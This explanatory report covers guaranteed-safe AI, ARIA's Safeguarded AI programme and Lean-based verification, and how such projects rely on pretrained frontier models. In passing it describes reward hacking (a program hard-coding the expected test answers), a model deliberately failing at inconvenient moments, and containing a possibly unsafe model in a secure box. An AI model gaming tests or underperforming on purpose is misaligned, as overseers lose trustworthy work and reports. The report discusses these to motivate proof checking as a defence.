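# How guaranteed-safe AI projects depend on pretrained frontier language models

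## Guaranteed-safe AI and the ways a project can depend on a pretrained model

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which a system's developers prove that it is safe, or prove a numerical bound on its risk, in a way that other people can check independently. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) introduced the name for a family of related research efforts. Much other safety work focuses on training the AI to behave well, testing it and monitoring it in use. Guaranteed-safe AI relies mainly on the proof, and a sound proof is equally valid whether a careful engineer or an unreliable machine wrote it.

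The approach has since become part of research policy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its priorities. This includes work on verified code, world models with formal guarantees, and systems built from smaller verified components. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, runs a £59m programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027.

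Many projects use general language models, whose developers trained them on a large part of the internet, to write proofs and do much of the surrounding work. The 2024 paper also sketches an alternative, a prover (the AI or program that searches for a proof) trained only on mathematics and computer science. Such a knowledge-restricted prover would learn little about people or the world, so it would have little knowledge to draw on if its aims turned out to be bad. Whether anyone would use one depends partly on how much today's projects need general models, and a project can need them in several different ways.

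### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe system by three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

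The proof holds only relative to the model and the specification, so it does not cover any part of reality that the model omits or any harm that the specification fails to forbid. The guarantee need not be absolute. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that now governs ARIA's programme, Ammann gives one example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing.

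The framework does not restrict how developers make the AI at the core of the system, so it can be a pretrained language model or a hand-written controller. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose using language models to help draft world models and specifications and translate them into formal language. The plan therefore included some reliance on general models from the start, in the same paper that sketches a restricted prover.

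### An example: keys on a private network

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20m call for proposals in cybersecurity, contains an example small enough to follow through all three parts. A company links its laptops and servers over the internet with WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections. Two devices can communicate only if they hold each other's keys. A control program enrols new devices, gives each one the keys that company policy allows, replaces old keys and cuts off any device whose access an administrator revokes. The attacker in the example can read or alter the control program's traffic, try to enrol their own device, or take over a legitimate laptop and use outdated settings to reach other machines. Researchers have verified parts of WireGuard. Control programs like this one, including Tailscale's, are widely used, but ARIA knows of no formal verification of one.

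A simplified world model for this case records the enrolled devices, the company's policy and the keys each device holds. It also includes the events that can change them, which are enrolment, approval, key replacement, policy changes and revocation. The model assumes that WireGuard's encryption works and that the company identifies its staff correctly. ARIA also treats staff identification as a trusted input.

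The specification could require that whenever device A holds the key of device B, both are enrolled, neither is revoked, and policy allows A to reach B. The code is the control program. The proof is by induction on events. An empty network satisfies the condition trivially. For each event, the prover must show that if the condition held before, it still holds afterwards. Suppose a programmer wrote a revocation routine that removes a stolen laptop from the list but leaves its key on the file server. The condition can then hold before the revocation and fail after it, so the induction fails at that case and no valid proof exists. If the proof succeeds for every event, no sequence of events can leave a revoked device with access.

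That last claim holds inside the model. A real file server may be offline when the update goes out and keep the stolen laptop's key until it reconnects. If the model treats all updates as instant, the proof does not cover this case.

In a guaranteed-safe AI project, an AI could write the world model, the specification, the code or the proof. ARIA warns in its call that proposals are unlikely to be competitive unless they make AI central to their method.

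### Why finding a proof is hard and checking it is cheap

A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A checker can verify it mechanically by comparing each step with the rules. Finding a proof is much harder, because at most points many steps are legal and few lead to a proof. With ten legal continuations at each step, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences of thirty steps, but the checker has to examine only the thirty steps of the proof it is given. Real provers discard most of those sequences early, and checking a single step in a modern system can require a long computation, but finding a proof is still much harder than checking it.

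Suppose the control program keeps a record of which devices hold which keys and, on a revocation, deletes the revoked device's key from every machine in the record. The induction then works only if the record is complete. Because the specification doesn't mention a record, the prover has to come up with an extra condition ("every device that holds the key appears in the record") and show that each event preserves it before proving the original claim. Finding this condition takes insight, but checking it is routine once someone has written it down.

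That kind of work has taken a lot of labor. ARIA puts the verification of seL4, the small core of an operating system, at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than 350 lines per person-year. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

### Lean and its kernel

Much of this work now uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. People write definitions, statements and proofs in Lean, and a computer checks them. According to the Lean manual, Leonardo de Moura started the project at Microsoft Research in 2013. Users usually write proofs with tactics, short commands like "simplify this" or "split into cases", which Lean expands into complete formal proofs.

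A small program called the kernel then checks the result. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a faulty tactic cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. The online guide *What is the kernel?* gives the general principle, known as the de Bruijn criterion, that a reader can ignore any errors in the search for a proof and rely on the checker alone. The same principle applies when a language model does the searching.

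Because the kernel is small, other people can write their own and compare results. Slides from Lean (2026) list versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and note that a disagreement between two kernels can reveal a bug that neither would catch alone. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a checker that can verify all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and runs only 20 to 50% slower than the original kernel. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a bug, fixed in July, that let a malicious program get the official kernel to accept a proof of anything, including a plain contradiction. An independent checker called nanoda did not have that bug, though it had recently had a different one.

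The kernel is one part of what engineers call the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proved guarantee to hold. The trusted base also includes the specification, the world model and less obvious components such as the runtime, the supporting code on which a program runs. In *Lean*, a lecture given in March, de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had converted zlib, a data-compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a later test of a verified zlib by fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of unusual input. The test found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover.

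### Pretraining, frontier models and autoformalization

The AI in the zlib story got its abilities from pretraining. In pretraining, developers have a neural network repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection that comes largely from the internet. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts, programming, a fair amount of mathematics, and a great deal about how people think and argue. Further training turns it into an assistant or an agent. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time, and the current ones, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, all begin with pretraining.

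Autoformalization is the machine translation of informal statements into a formal language such as Lean. It draws on both halves of that training, since the translator has to understand what a sentence means to its human author and how to express it in Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude, working mostly on its own, produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August. Its technical report on the run counts 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, most of them machine-written. In the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, Naskręcki (2026) calls the kernel the sole referee of such work and warns that a proof can pass the kernel's check but prove the wrong theorem.

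### A removal test

It is more useful to ask what a project could not deliver without an internet-pretrained model, or could deliver only later or at higher cost, than to ask whether it "uses AI".

*lf-lean*, from the AI program-verification company Theorem, describes the translation of a textbook, *Logical Foundations*, into Lean from Rocq, an older proof assistant. The book contains 1,276 formal statements, and frontier models produced verified translations of 97% of them without human help. Theorem puts the human effort for the whole book at about two person-days, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand, a ratio of roughly 350. Under the removal test, the project would still be possible without the models, but it would cost much more and take much longer.

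The ratio of 350 is better read as an upper limit on how much this project gained from pretrained models than as a measurement of the gain. The 2.75 years are the company's own estimate, which assumes that without a frontier model a person would do the work by hand. But verification engineers would still have other tools, including the automated solvers they used long before language models, and possibly provers trained only on mathematics. The better those substitutes are, the less the project would lose without pretrained models.

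The answer would probably be similar for the control program. Engineers verified seL4 without any language model, and a small team could verify a key-distribution program the same way. At seL4's pace, 3,000 lines of code would take close to nine person-years. ARIA gives its teams, typically two to four people, six weeks to build and verify each target before a separate team attacks it. The comparison is crude because an operating-system core is unusually hard to verify, but teams would be very unlikely to meet a schedule like ARIA's without a language model.

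The result of the test also depends on when the models are removed. If they disappeared tomorrow, existing code and proofs would remain, and a project near its end might be barely affected. It is more informative to suppose that the models had never been available to the project or to the people who made its tools and data.

### Five kinds of dependence

A project depends on a frontier model most plainly when it calls one directly. An engineer gives the model a statement in Lean, the model returns a proof, and Lean's kernel checks it. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, this way on a set of Lean verification problems. It produced specifications they judged arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems. This kind of dependence is easy to see. Switching to a rival frontier model reduces reliance on one supplier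 but doesn't change the answer to the removal test.

A team can also fine-tune a pretrained model on proofs, which means further training its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open prover for Lean, this way from its general model. The finished prover still depends on the earlier training for its abilities, even if it runs on the team's own computers and writes only Lean. Further training on proofs also does not reliably erase what the model learned about everything else.

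Dependence through data is harder to spot. A prover can start from random weights and never train on web text, yet still depend on a general model that wrote or translated its training problems. Formal proofs are scarce compared with ordinary mathematical prose, so a team that wants millions of exercises has good reason to generate them with a language model. In the network example, a team might ask a language model to invent ten thousand access policies and the matching Lean statements, then train a small prover only on those.

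General models also help to build the tools. In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, de Moura writes that AI is a co-author on many of the code changes made by the organisation that develops Lean, which "cannot imagine building Lean without it". Anyone who uses a recent version therefore depends slightly on AI, even a mathematician who writes every proof by hand. How much this matters depends on where the AI's code is used, because a mistake in the kernel can undermine every proof it checks, while one in an editor plug-in is only an inconvenience.

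Finally, a project can depend on pretrained models by planning to leave a task to the AI companies. ARIA moved £18m away from training its own models after frontier AI advanced faster than it expected, and in its cybersecurity call it asks for targets that become more ambitious as AI capabilities grow. Such a funder may own no models. If frontier progress stopped, or the companies withdrew access, the programme would lack the stronger models that its later stages were planned around.

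One project can depend on a pretrained model in all five ways at once. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to replace the general model, because a knowledge-restricted prover could take over the direct calls for proofs without changing the other four kinds of dependence.

### Needing a model's ability and needing to trust it

A project may be unable to work without a model and still not need to trust it. An AI can do the work on the control program at four points, which differ sharply in how much the project must trust the model.

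| Work | What it contains in the network example | What can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Devices, keys, policy, events | Human review, comparison with the real network |
| Specification | The rule about who may hold whose key | Human review, attacks by an independent team |
| Code | The control program | The attempt to prove it correct fails |
| Proof | The induction over events | The kernel rejects it |

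For the code and the proof, the language model's ability is nearly all that matters. If the model writes a revocation routine that leaves the old key on the file server, the routine cannot be proved correct, and if the model then invents a proof, the kernel will reject it. ARIA summarizes this as "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) describes the same division of labour for machine learning in general, with AI systems that output a checkable certificate with each result.

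Treating a model as untrusted takes some work in practice. The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with proofs from someone who is trying to cheat. For these cases, it recommends that the user write the theorem statement separately, in a trusted environment, and run a tool called comparator. The tool builds the submitted proof in an isolated sandbox and checks that it proves exactly that statement.

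The world model and the specification have no such check. A rule that omits revoked devices is still a valid formula, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of it. Either a person reads and understands the rule, or the project trusts whoever wrote it. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over the search for proofs. De Moura warns that a user who cannot read the formal statement may ask an AI for a plain-language summary and then rely on that instead. Any competent model can write the summary, but the user has to trust it completely.

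Even when the kernel works correctly, the model's reliability still has some value. The kernel can reject a bad proof but cannot produce a good one, so a model that fails often, or deliberately fails at inconvenient moments, leaves the project with nothing to check. Ammann lists this among the programme's open questions, writing that the leverage from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are".

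### Degrees of knowledge restriction

Provers can also be ranked by how restricted their training data is. The strictest level allows only formal material, meaning statements and proofs in Lean or a similar language, many of them machine-generated. The next level allows mathematics and code, including textbooks, research papers and software. This data contains more information about the world than the label "mathematics and code" suggests, because programmers write comments, name variables after real things and argue in project files, and a textbook problem about interest rates includes some economics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sketches a restricted prover trained on mathematics and computer science, which belongs roughly at this level.

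Training on filtered web text is a still looser restriction. Developers start with ordinary web text and remove chosen subjects, such as psychology, politics and writing about AI. How restricted the result is depends entirely on the filter, and one that removes only recipes for weapons leaves in nearly all knowledge of people. Frontier models are usually trained on unrestricted web text. Their developers clean it for quality and may remove some dangerous material, but they don't try to keep the model ignorant of the world. Provers of the two stricter degrees clearly count as knowledge-restricted, while a prover trained on filtered web text counts only if the filter aimed at general knowledge and removed most of it.

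The degree has to describe all of a system's training. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 belongs with unrestricted web text, even though its later training concentrated on proofs, because the general model it was built on was trained on web text. Google DeepMind's original AlphaGeometry is at the strict end because its language model learned only from machine-generated geometry proofs, and the removal test would leave it almost unchanged. AlphaProof, from the same company, is harder to classify. Its network was first trained on mathematics and code, which makes it fairly restricted, but it then trained mostly on problems that Google's general model Gemini had translated into Lean.

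## How Safeguarded AI came to rely on frontier models

ARIA built Safeguarded AI around frontier models from the start. In the first version of its thesis, published in early 2024, ARIA aimed to show that these models could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Over the next two years, it changed its plans for who would adapt the models and how closely they would be confined.

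### The plan for a contained frontier model

In 2025 the programme had three parts. Some teams would build the languages and software that experts would use to write world models and specifications. One organisation would develop the machine learning. Other teams would apply the results in areas such as energy, transport and healthcare. ARIA called the intended product a gatekeeper, a set of AI tools and formal models for finding and reducing the risks of other AI agents.

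ARIA's first call for the machine-learning work, in April 2025, described two uses for frontier AI. Models at or below roughly human ability would help experts write the world model and the specification. A much more capable model, which ARIA considered unsafe to deploy directly, would run inside a secure box. It would produce a solution to one specific task and a proof certificate, which is evidence that a checker can verify.

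Suppose a grid operator wants software that decides, minute by minute, which power stations run. Engineers and their AI assistants would write a model of the power stations, lines and demand, and a specification, such as a limit on the probability that any line overloads in the next hour. The boxed frontier model would then design a controller and a certificate for it. If the certificate passed the check, the operator would install the controller, and the frontier model would stay in the box. In its second call, in June 2025, ARIA described this arrangement as a "secure production facility" for narrower AI applications with guarantees.

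Like the knowledge-restricted prover, the box is a precaution in case a very capable model has bad aims. But the boxed model would know a great deal about people, so safety would depend on controlling its output.

ARIA also wanted to answer the objection that an AI trained to produce provably safe solutions would never be economically competitive, even if someone eventually managed to specify real-world safety. It hoped to show that its certified controllers would perform better and be more robust than uncertified alternatives, such as a language model running in a loop as an agent.

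### £18m for one non-profit

ARIA set aside £18m of the programme's £59m for a single UK non-profit that would do all the machine-learning work. It first offered up to £1m in total to as many as five small teams, which would spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Anyone could then apply for the main award by 1 October 2025. The work would run throughout 2026 and 2027.

Applicants had to show that other funders would put in at least £3.6m if ARIA made the award. Neither for-profit companies nor universities could host the work, though both could set up a separate non-profit to do it. ARIA expected the results to carry serious risks of misuse, so it asked for strong security and for a board whose only duty was to make decisions about the technology in the public interest. Applications could include up to 40 pages on governance, security and finance, and up to 10 on the technical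 plan.

ARIA also warned that it might fund nobody if no applicant gave it enough confidence.

### Which objectives assumed a pretrained model

ARIA wrote that the work would "primarily build on mainstream pre-trained frontier AI". It would fork a frontier model (take a copy to develop separately) and fine-tune it in several ways in parallel. In its summary of the four technical objectives, ARIA mentioned fine-tuning for three.

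| Objective | What the AI would do | Does ARIA's summary mention fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| World modelling | Turn human knowledge into a formal model that people can audit | Yes |
| Coherent reasoning | Draw correct conclusions from that model quickly | No |
| Safety verification | Show that a plan meets the specification, or estimate the risk that it does not | Yes |
| Policy training | Produce a controller that performs well and stays safe for a set period | Yes |

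World modelling is the stage that most clearly requires general knowledge. An AI that helps to model a power grid needs information about what electrical transformers do, how demand changes with the weather, and which such facts matter for overloads. ARIA wanted the world model to agree with current science and to predict the effects of any relevant intervention. A prover trained only on formal mathematics would lack the knowledge to help at this stage.

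Coherent reasoning is a different kind of problem, because even a correct world model can be too large to reason about exactly. A grid with 300 lines, each either working or broken, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. ARIA suggested two ways to cope. In amortised inference, a team trains a neural network on many probability questions about the model, so that it can estimate answers to new questions without working them out from scratch. Alternatively, a network can guide where an exact search algorithm looks first. Poor guidance wastes time but does not produce a wrong answer, because the algorithm still checks what it finds. A team could plausibly train either kind of network from random weights on problems generated from the world model, without any web text.

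For safety verification, ARIA's first suggestion was to use in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, to drive a search for proofs. A formally verified program would then check the proofs. Because the world model is uncertain, the verifier might only be able to put an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and it would reject any plan whose bound was above a threshold. If the threshold were one in a million per hour and the best available bound for a plan were one in 10,000 per hour, the verifier would reject the plan even if the true risk were far below the threshold. ARIA also allowed amortised inference for verification, but this gives a weaker guarantee because its estimates are sure to become correct only as computing power grows without limit, so no actual run amounts to a proof.

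Policy training would produce the controller. Its guarantee would cover a fixed period ahead, such as the next hour. If verification failed, a backup controller would take over that performed less well but stayed safe in a wider range of situations. On the grid, the backup might keep expensive spare power stations running. ARIA described this objective as fine-tuning too, although pretraining on web text seems less necessary here than for world modelling, because engineers have long trained controllers from scratch in simulation.

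The machine-learning plan that David Dalrymple put out for funding as the programme's director started from a forked frontier model. He was lead author on the 2024 paper that sketches a prover without general knowledge, but ARIA did not ask for one in either of its 2025 calls. It asked applicants to measure their progress against off-the-shelf tools and to forecast how much of that progress would come from general improvements in AI.

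The plan would also have depended on AI companies for model weights, which the non-profit would have needed to fine-tune a model in its own facility. It could have used an open-weight model or reached an agreement with a developer. ARIA encouraged such an agreement by inviting leading AI companies to create affiliated non-profits, and it listed licensing agreements among the possible forms of affiliation.

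### Why ARIA cancelled the award

ARIA never awarded the £18m. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). He had told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they shouldn't just stop the selection. Dalrymple quickly agreed that they should, and so did the chief executive.

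Dalrymple thought a dedicated team had become much less valuable because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". "By default" means that the AI companies would develop the capabilities anyway, as part of making better general models. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He also cited METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, whose evaluations of the last four or five models showed the same trend.

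The evidence for this forecast was stronger for some objectives than for others. The METR data printed with the interview cover software work. Writing a formal proof is close to writing software, and the forecast has held up well there. Within a year, general models had proved a compression library correct and formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. Deciding whether a model of a power grid omits something important is less like programming, and progress is harder to measure because no proof kernel can check the answer.

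The forecast also covers only part of what ARIA had planned to buy. The non-profit would have run the secure facility and decided which results to release, and better commercial models do not provide such a facility or an independent board. ARIA wrote in its new thesis in May 2026 that it had also changed course because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. It turned from promoting the gatekeeper as a condition for deploying powerful AI to making society more resilient.

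In practice, ARIA exchanged one form of dependence on frontier models for another. The specialised systems it gave up would have been fine-tuned frontier models, but the non-profit would have held its own copy and could have kept using it if a company raised its prices or withdrew a product. A team that calls a commercial model over the internet lacks this protection unless it can switch to another supplier or to an open-weight model.

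Dalrymple also expected Safeguarded AI to influence frontier models. ARIA would release its tools as open source, and AI companies could use them to train their next models. A common problem in such training is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes 200 tests can write one that just contains the 200 expected answers. This trick fails if the program must come with a proof that it is correct for every input the specification covers. Models trained with ARIA's tools would also be better at using them, which would make the tools more valuable.

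### Tools for fleets of AI agents

Nora Ammann, who was the programme's technical specialist when ARIA dropped the award, wrote the May 2026 thesis as programme director. In it, ARIA moves the £18m to tooling that "lets fleets of AI agents produce formally verified artifacts". This was a large increase on an earlier call, which had offered £14.2m for all the teams that would build the programme's infrastructure and interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025).

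The change also altered the labels. "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning in the 2025 documents and has meant applications since May 2026.

ARIA argues that new tools are needed because today's proof software is designed for human users. A mathematician edits a text file, waits for the checker and edits again. Hundreds of AI agents working at once on a proof far larger than any existing one would get in each other's way. ARIA wants to store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects in a shared database. Each agent would work on its own copy, try its own approach and merge its results later.

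The network control program from the previous section shows why the storage matters. Suppose one agent speeds up enrolment by sending keys to devices that an administrator hasn't yet approved, while a second agent proves that only approved devices hold keys. The agents edited different files, so an ordinary version-control system could merge their work without reporting a conflict. The system ARIA wants would refuse the merge and identify the condition that the first agent's change broke. It would also accept a new theorem only with a proof, and would recheck only what the change affected.

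ARIA wrote these requirements with language models in mind. It suggests the checker might run next to the language model that generates the proofs, so that an agent quickly learns whether a step has worked. It does not tie the tools to a particular model. To show how fast agents now produce software, it cites Claude Opus 4.6, which on its own rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken an estimated 2 to 17 weeks of human effort.

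A knowledge-restricted prover could probably use much of this infrastructure, since a database that requires proofs can accept them from any source. The prover would be less useful in the human-facing part of the toolkit, where the AI has to understand ordinary language. ARIA wants people and AI to write world models and specifications together, moving back and forth between what someone says they want and a formal statement of it.

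The new thesis contains no plan for a secure facility. In 2025 ARIA planned to contain a model that might not be steerable, but in 2026 it relies mainly on proof checking. ARIA lists as an open question whether it should assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". It intends to keep monitoring how well alignment methods, which developers use to make a model pursue the aims they intend, work as models improve.

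### What ARIA asks of its cybersecurity teams

The applications money went first to cybersecurity. In May 2026 ARIA offered £20m for three to six teams that would build and verify software, at about £2.5m to £3.5m each, and for one independent team that would attack that software. Projects could start in September 2026 and would end by November 2027. Each eight-week sprint has six weeks of building and verifying, one of attacks, and one in which the team studies the damage and chooses a new target.

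ARIA made the use of AI a condition in several ways. It looks for "concrete evidence that AI is a load-bearing part of the workflow", and one of its selection criteria is that AI should make possible what human effort alone could not. It will judge finished projects partly by how far AI extended what the team could do. The attacking team has to use AI too. Together with the warning about proposals that do not make AI central, these requirements come close to selecting projects by the removal test, since a team that could do equally well without AI would score badly.

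The criterion does not require a frontier model or even a pretrained one, so a team with a prover trained only on mathematics could apply. The team would probably struggle with the rest of the application, because ARIA asks how it will use AI "across the full workflow", and the prover would help little with reading a protocol standard, drafting the specification or planning an attack. People could do those jobs, but the team would have to keep to the same eight-week cycle as its rivals.

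Ammann was more direct in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter in the Society for Technological Advancement's newsletter, SoTA Letters. She urged teams to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". Much of the evidence she gave for the bet came from general models. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 formal specifications, off-the-shelf language models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a verification language, but for only 27% of those in Lean. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so it did not test the harder task of deciding what to prove.

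ARIA's budget guidance gives a rough idea of how much AI it expects the teams to use. It estimates that a team will budget up to £200,000 for computing per sprint, on average. From the start of September 2026 to the end of November 2027 is 65 weeks, which would be enough for eight sprints with no breaks. ARIA plans short breaks around its main events, so seven is a reasonable guess:

7 × £200,000 = £1.4m

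The £1.4m ceiling is 40% of a £3.5m award and 56% of a £2.5m award. A team with the smaller award that spent the full £1.4m would have £1.1m left for salaries and everything else over 15 months. A team that joined for only ten months would fit in about five sprints, so its ceiling would be £1m, which is 29% of the larger award or 40% of the smaller one.

These figures are estimates of the maximum, and actual spending could be much lower. Some of the money would go to compiling code, running proof checkers and testing programs on large numbers of inputs rather than to calls to language models, and a team might also rent processors to fine-tune its own model. But two to four people seem unlikely to spend £200,000 in eight weeks on compiling and checking alone. The size of the allowance suggests that ARIA expects heavy use of AI models, whether the teams pay a supplier for each call or run the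 models themselves.

### The eight funded projects

ARIA has since gone beyond the scale it set out in the call. According to its *Insights* page, it is spending £22m on eight new projects to investigate whether AI is useful for proving that production-grade software and hardware work as intended. The average is £2.75m per project, within the range that ARIA had offered to building teams. The announcement does not name the teams, their targets or their models.

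The announcement doesn't establish that all eight depend on a particular company's frontier model. If ARIA applied its published criteria, each building team convinced reviewers that AI would do a substantial part of the work. Using a commercial frontier model is currently the simplest way to meet that requirement, but a team could also have proposed a fine-tuned open model, or a mixture of language models and older automated solvers.

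The choice of target would affect how much general knowledge a team needs. ARIA's call gave six examples but let applicants propose others. One example is a server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines. SSH is defined by published standards written in English, and the proof would have to show that the server follows them whatever bytes an attacker sends. Before anyone can prove this, a person or an AI has to read the standards and decide what they mean where the wording is loose. ARIA points to the same problem in hardware, where the only description of a processor's behaviour is often a prose manual hundreds of pages long.

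Another example is a proof-checking kernel with a proof of its own soundness, meaning that any theorem it accepts follows from the axioms. The specification is mathematical from the start. The team would define a logic precisely and prove that the program implements it. A restricted prover would be much better suited to this target than to SSH, although people or a general model would still have to handle practical matters such as speed and users' needs.

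Two further examples are about AI systems themselves. In one, a team would prove that every output of an AI service, including every command to another program, passes through a fixed series of checks. The proof would not show that the checks recognise harmful output. In the other, a team would build a runtime that gives each AI agent explicit permissions for files, tools and network connections, and would prove that a compromised agent cannot exceed them. Both specifications are about the structure of a program, so a prover could work on them without any information about the AI's possible outputs or goals.

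The remaining examples are the WireGuard control program and a server for TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Both have to work with existing software in many configurations, so a large part of the job is engineering that requires ordinary technical knowledge.

Even within cybersecurity, the need for a general model varies by task. It is greatest when the team has to turn an English document or a messy existing system into a formal statement. The need is smaller once that statement exists, although the prover still has to be good enough to finish within a six-week build.

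### Theory projects that may need no language model

The programme's theory teams have a much less obvious need for frontier AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists more than twenty theory projects, at least seven of which have closed. The teams' joint task is to define the languages in which others will write world models, specifications and certificates, and to give every expression in those languages an exact mathematical meaning. ARIA compares the intended result to a dissertation-length definition.

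Much of this is traditional mathematics, of a kind that long predates language models. Amar Hadzihasanovic at Tallinn University of Technology leads a project on Petri nets, which are diagrams of how events use up and produce resources. Alex Kavvos at the University of Bristol studies a form of world model called event structures, which record which events must come before others and which exclude each other. ARIA also funds Nicola Gambino at the University of Manchester to work on a unified meaning for the different modelling languages. Some teams may use an AI assistant to draft text or try out lemmas, but nothing in the project titles suggests that the work depends on one.

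Several projects involve neural networks, usually as the thing to verify. Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford works on formal certification of AI agents, and Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey lead a project on logical foundations for verified machine learning. A network that controls a motor may need a certificate whether or not anyone uses a language model to find one.

One project shows how a useful prover can do without general knowledge altogether. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads work on supermartingale certificates. A supermartingale is a quantity that changes at random but whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. For the power grid, suppose a team finds a function of the grid's state with these properties:

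- it is never negative;
- it equals 1 in the starting state;
- it is at least 1,000 in any state where a line is overloaded;
- its expected value never rises as the grid runs.

The probability that a line ever overloads is then at most 1 in 1,000. If it were higher, the overloaded states alone would raise the expected value above 1, which the last property rules out. This upper limit on the probability of harm is the kind of specification that ARIA intends for physical systems.

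Finding the function is the difficult part. A team can train a small neural network to represent it, using simulated runs of the grid, and then check the four properties with a separate program. If the check fails, the team adds the states where it failed to the training data. ARIA calls learned certificates of this general kind promising for systems too complicated for handwritten certificates. The network learns only about one grid, so it is about as knowledge-restricted, in the terms of the previous section, as a prover can be.

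However, the method works only with a finished world model to simulate and a precise definition of an overload, and someone has to write both. ARIA asked the theory teams for languages that people, "and, later, AI systems", could use to write them. The languages would still work without any frontier models. But ARIA wants to apply them to whole power grids and supply chains, and it is counting on general-purpose agents to write most of those world models.

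## Who writes the proofs: frontier models in Lean and program verification

General-purpose agents already write proofs for software verification. Most of them are ordinary commercial models that run in a loop with a proof checker. How easily a knowledge-restricted prover could replace them depends on how much of the work in that loop draws on general knowledge.

### One proof, step by step

In one problem from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), a language model must write a Lean function that adds two bit strings, and must prove that for any valid inputs the output is a valid bit string whose value is the sum. The Lean file defines a bit string as a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest bit first, so 001 stands for 4 and 11 for 3. The word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a temporary stand-in for missing work, marks where the function and the proof should go.

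The agent reads the file and chooses an approach. It could add column by column and prove by induction that the carry is always right. Or it could convert both strings to ordinary numbers, add those and convert the answer back, which leaves only the conversion to prove correct. The specification allows this shortcut because it constrains only the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 took the second approach on a closely related problem, in a transcript that Yao (2026) reproduces in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, an MIT master's thesis.

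To turn a number n into bits, the agent's function takes the remainder of n divided by 2 as the lowest bit and repeats with the quotient. Showing that these bits have the value n again depends on a simple fact:

n mod 2 + 2 × ⌊n/2⌋ = n

Someone has almost certainly proved this lemma before, so the agent searches the library for it. Yao gave his agents a search tool with two engines, one that accepts a description in English and one that accepts a pattern, such as the shape of the formula above. Either can return the lemma's exact name, which the agent needs to use the lemma.

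Next the agent proposes its own lemmas. One would state that converting n to bits and back gives n, and another that the conversion produces only 0s and 1s. The agent drafts proofs of both and uses the lemmas to fill the second gap.

Then the agent submits the file. Lean compiles everything, and the harness (the program that passes messages between the model and its tools) checks for tricks such as a leftover "sorry" or a newly invented axiom. First attempts often fail for mundane reasons. In this file the bits are integers but the value is a natural number, a different type in Lean, so a lemma about natural numbers does not apply until the agent resolves the mismatch. In the Claude transcript, the agent had trouble with an arithmetic tactic and with indentation.

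Lean's error message gives the line that failed and usually the statement that remains unproved there. The agent uses the message to repair the proof and submits it again, until Lean accepts the file or the budget runs out. Cobblestone, a prover from Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), makes repair more efficient by keeping the parts of a failed proof that pass the check and redoing only the rest.

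Models divide their effort between searches and submissions very differently. In Yao's tests, GPT-5.4 ran about five searches for every submission. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, made three or four submissions for every search, and it solved the fewest problems of the six models he ran this way.

### Where general knowledge helps

A model trained on a lot of software can guess what a definition called "valid_bitstr" is for. A prover trained only on formal statements would have to work it out from the definition, which is slower but possible. Bursuc and colleagues tested something similar by adding a plain-English description of each task to the formal specification on one set of problems. The models did no better, and GPT-5's success rate in Dafny fell from 76% to 69%. This suggests that English descriptions add little once a precise specification exists. But the models had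 already learned English in training, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how a prover without that training would do.

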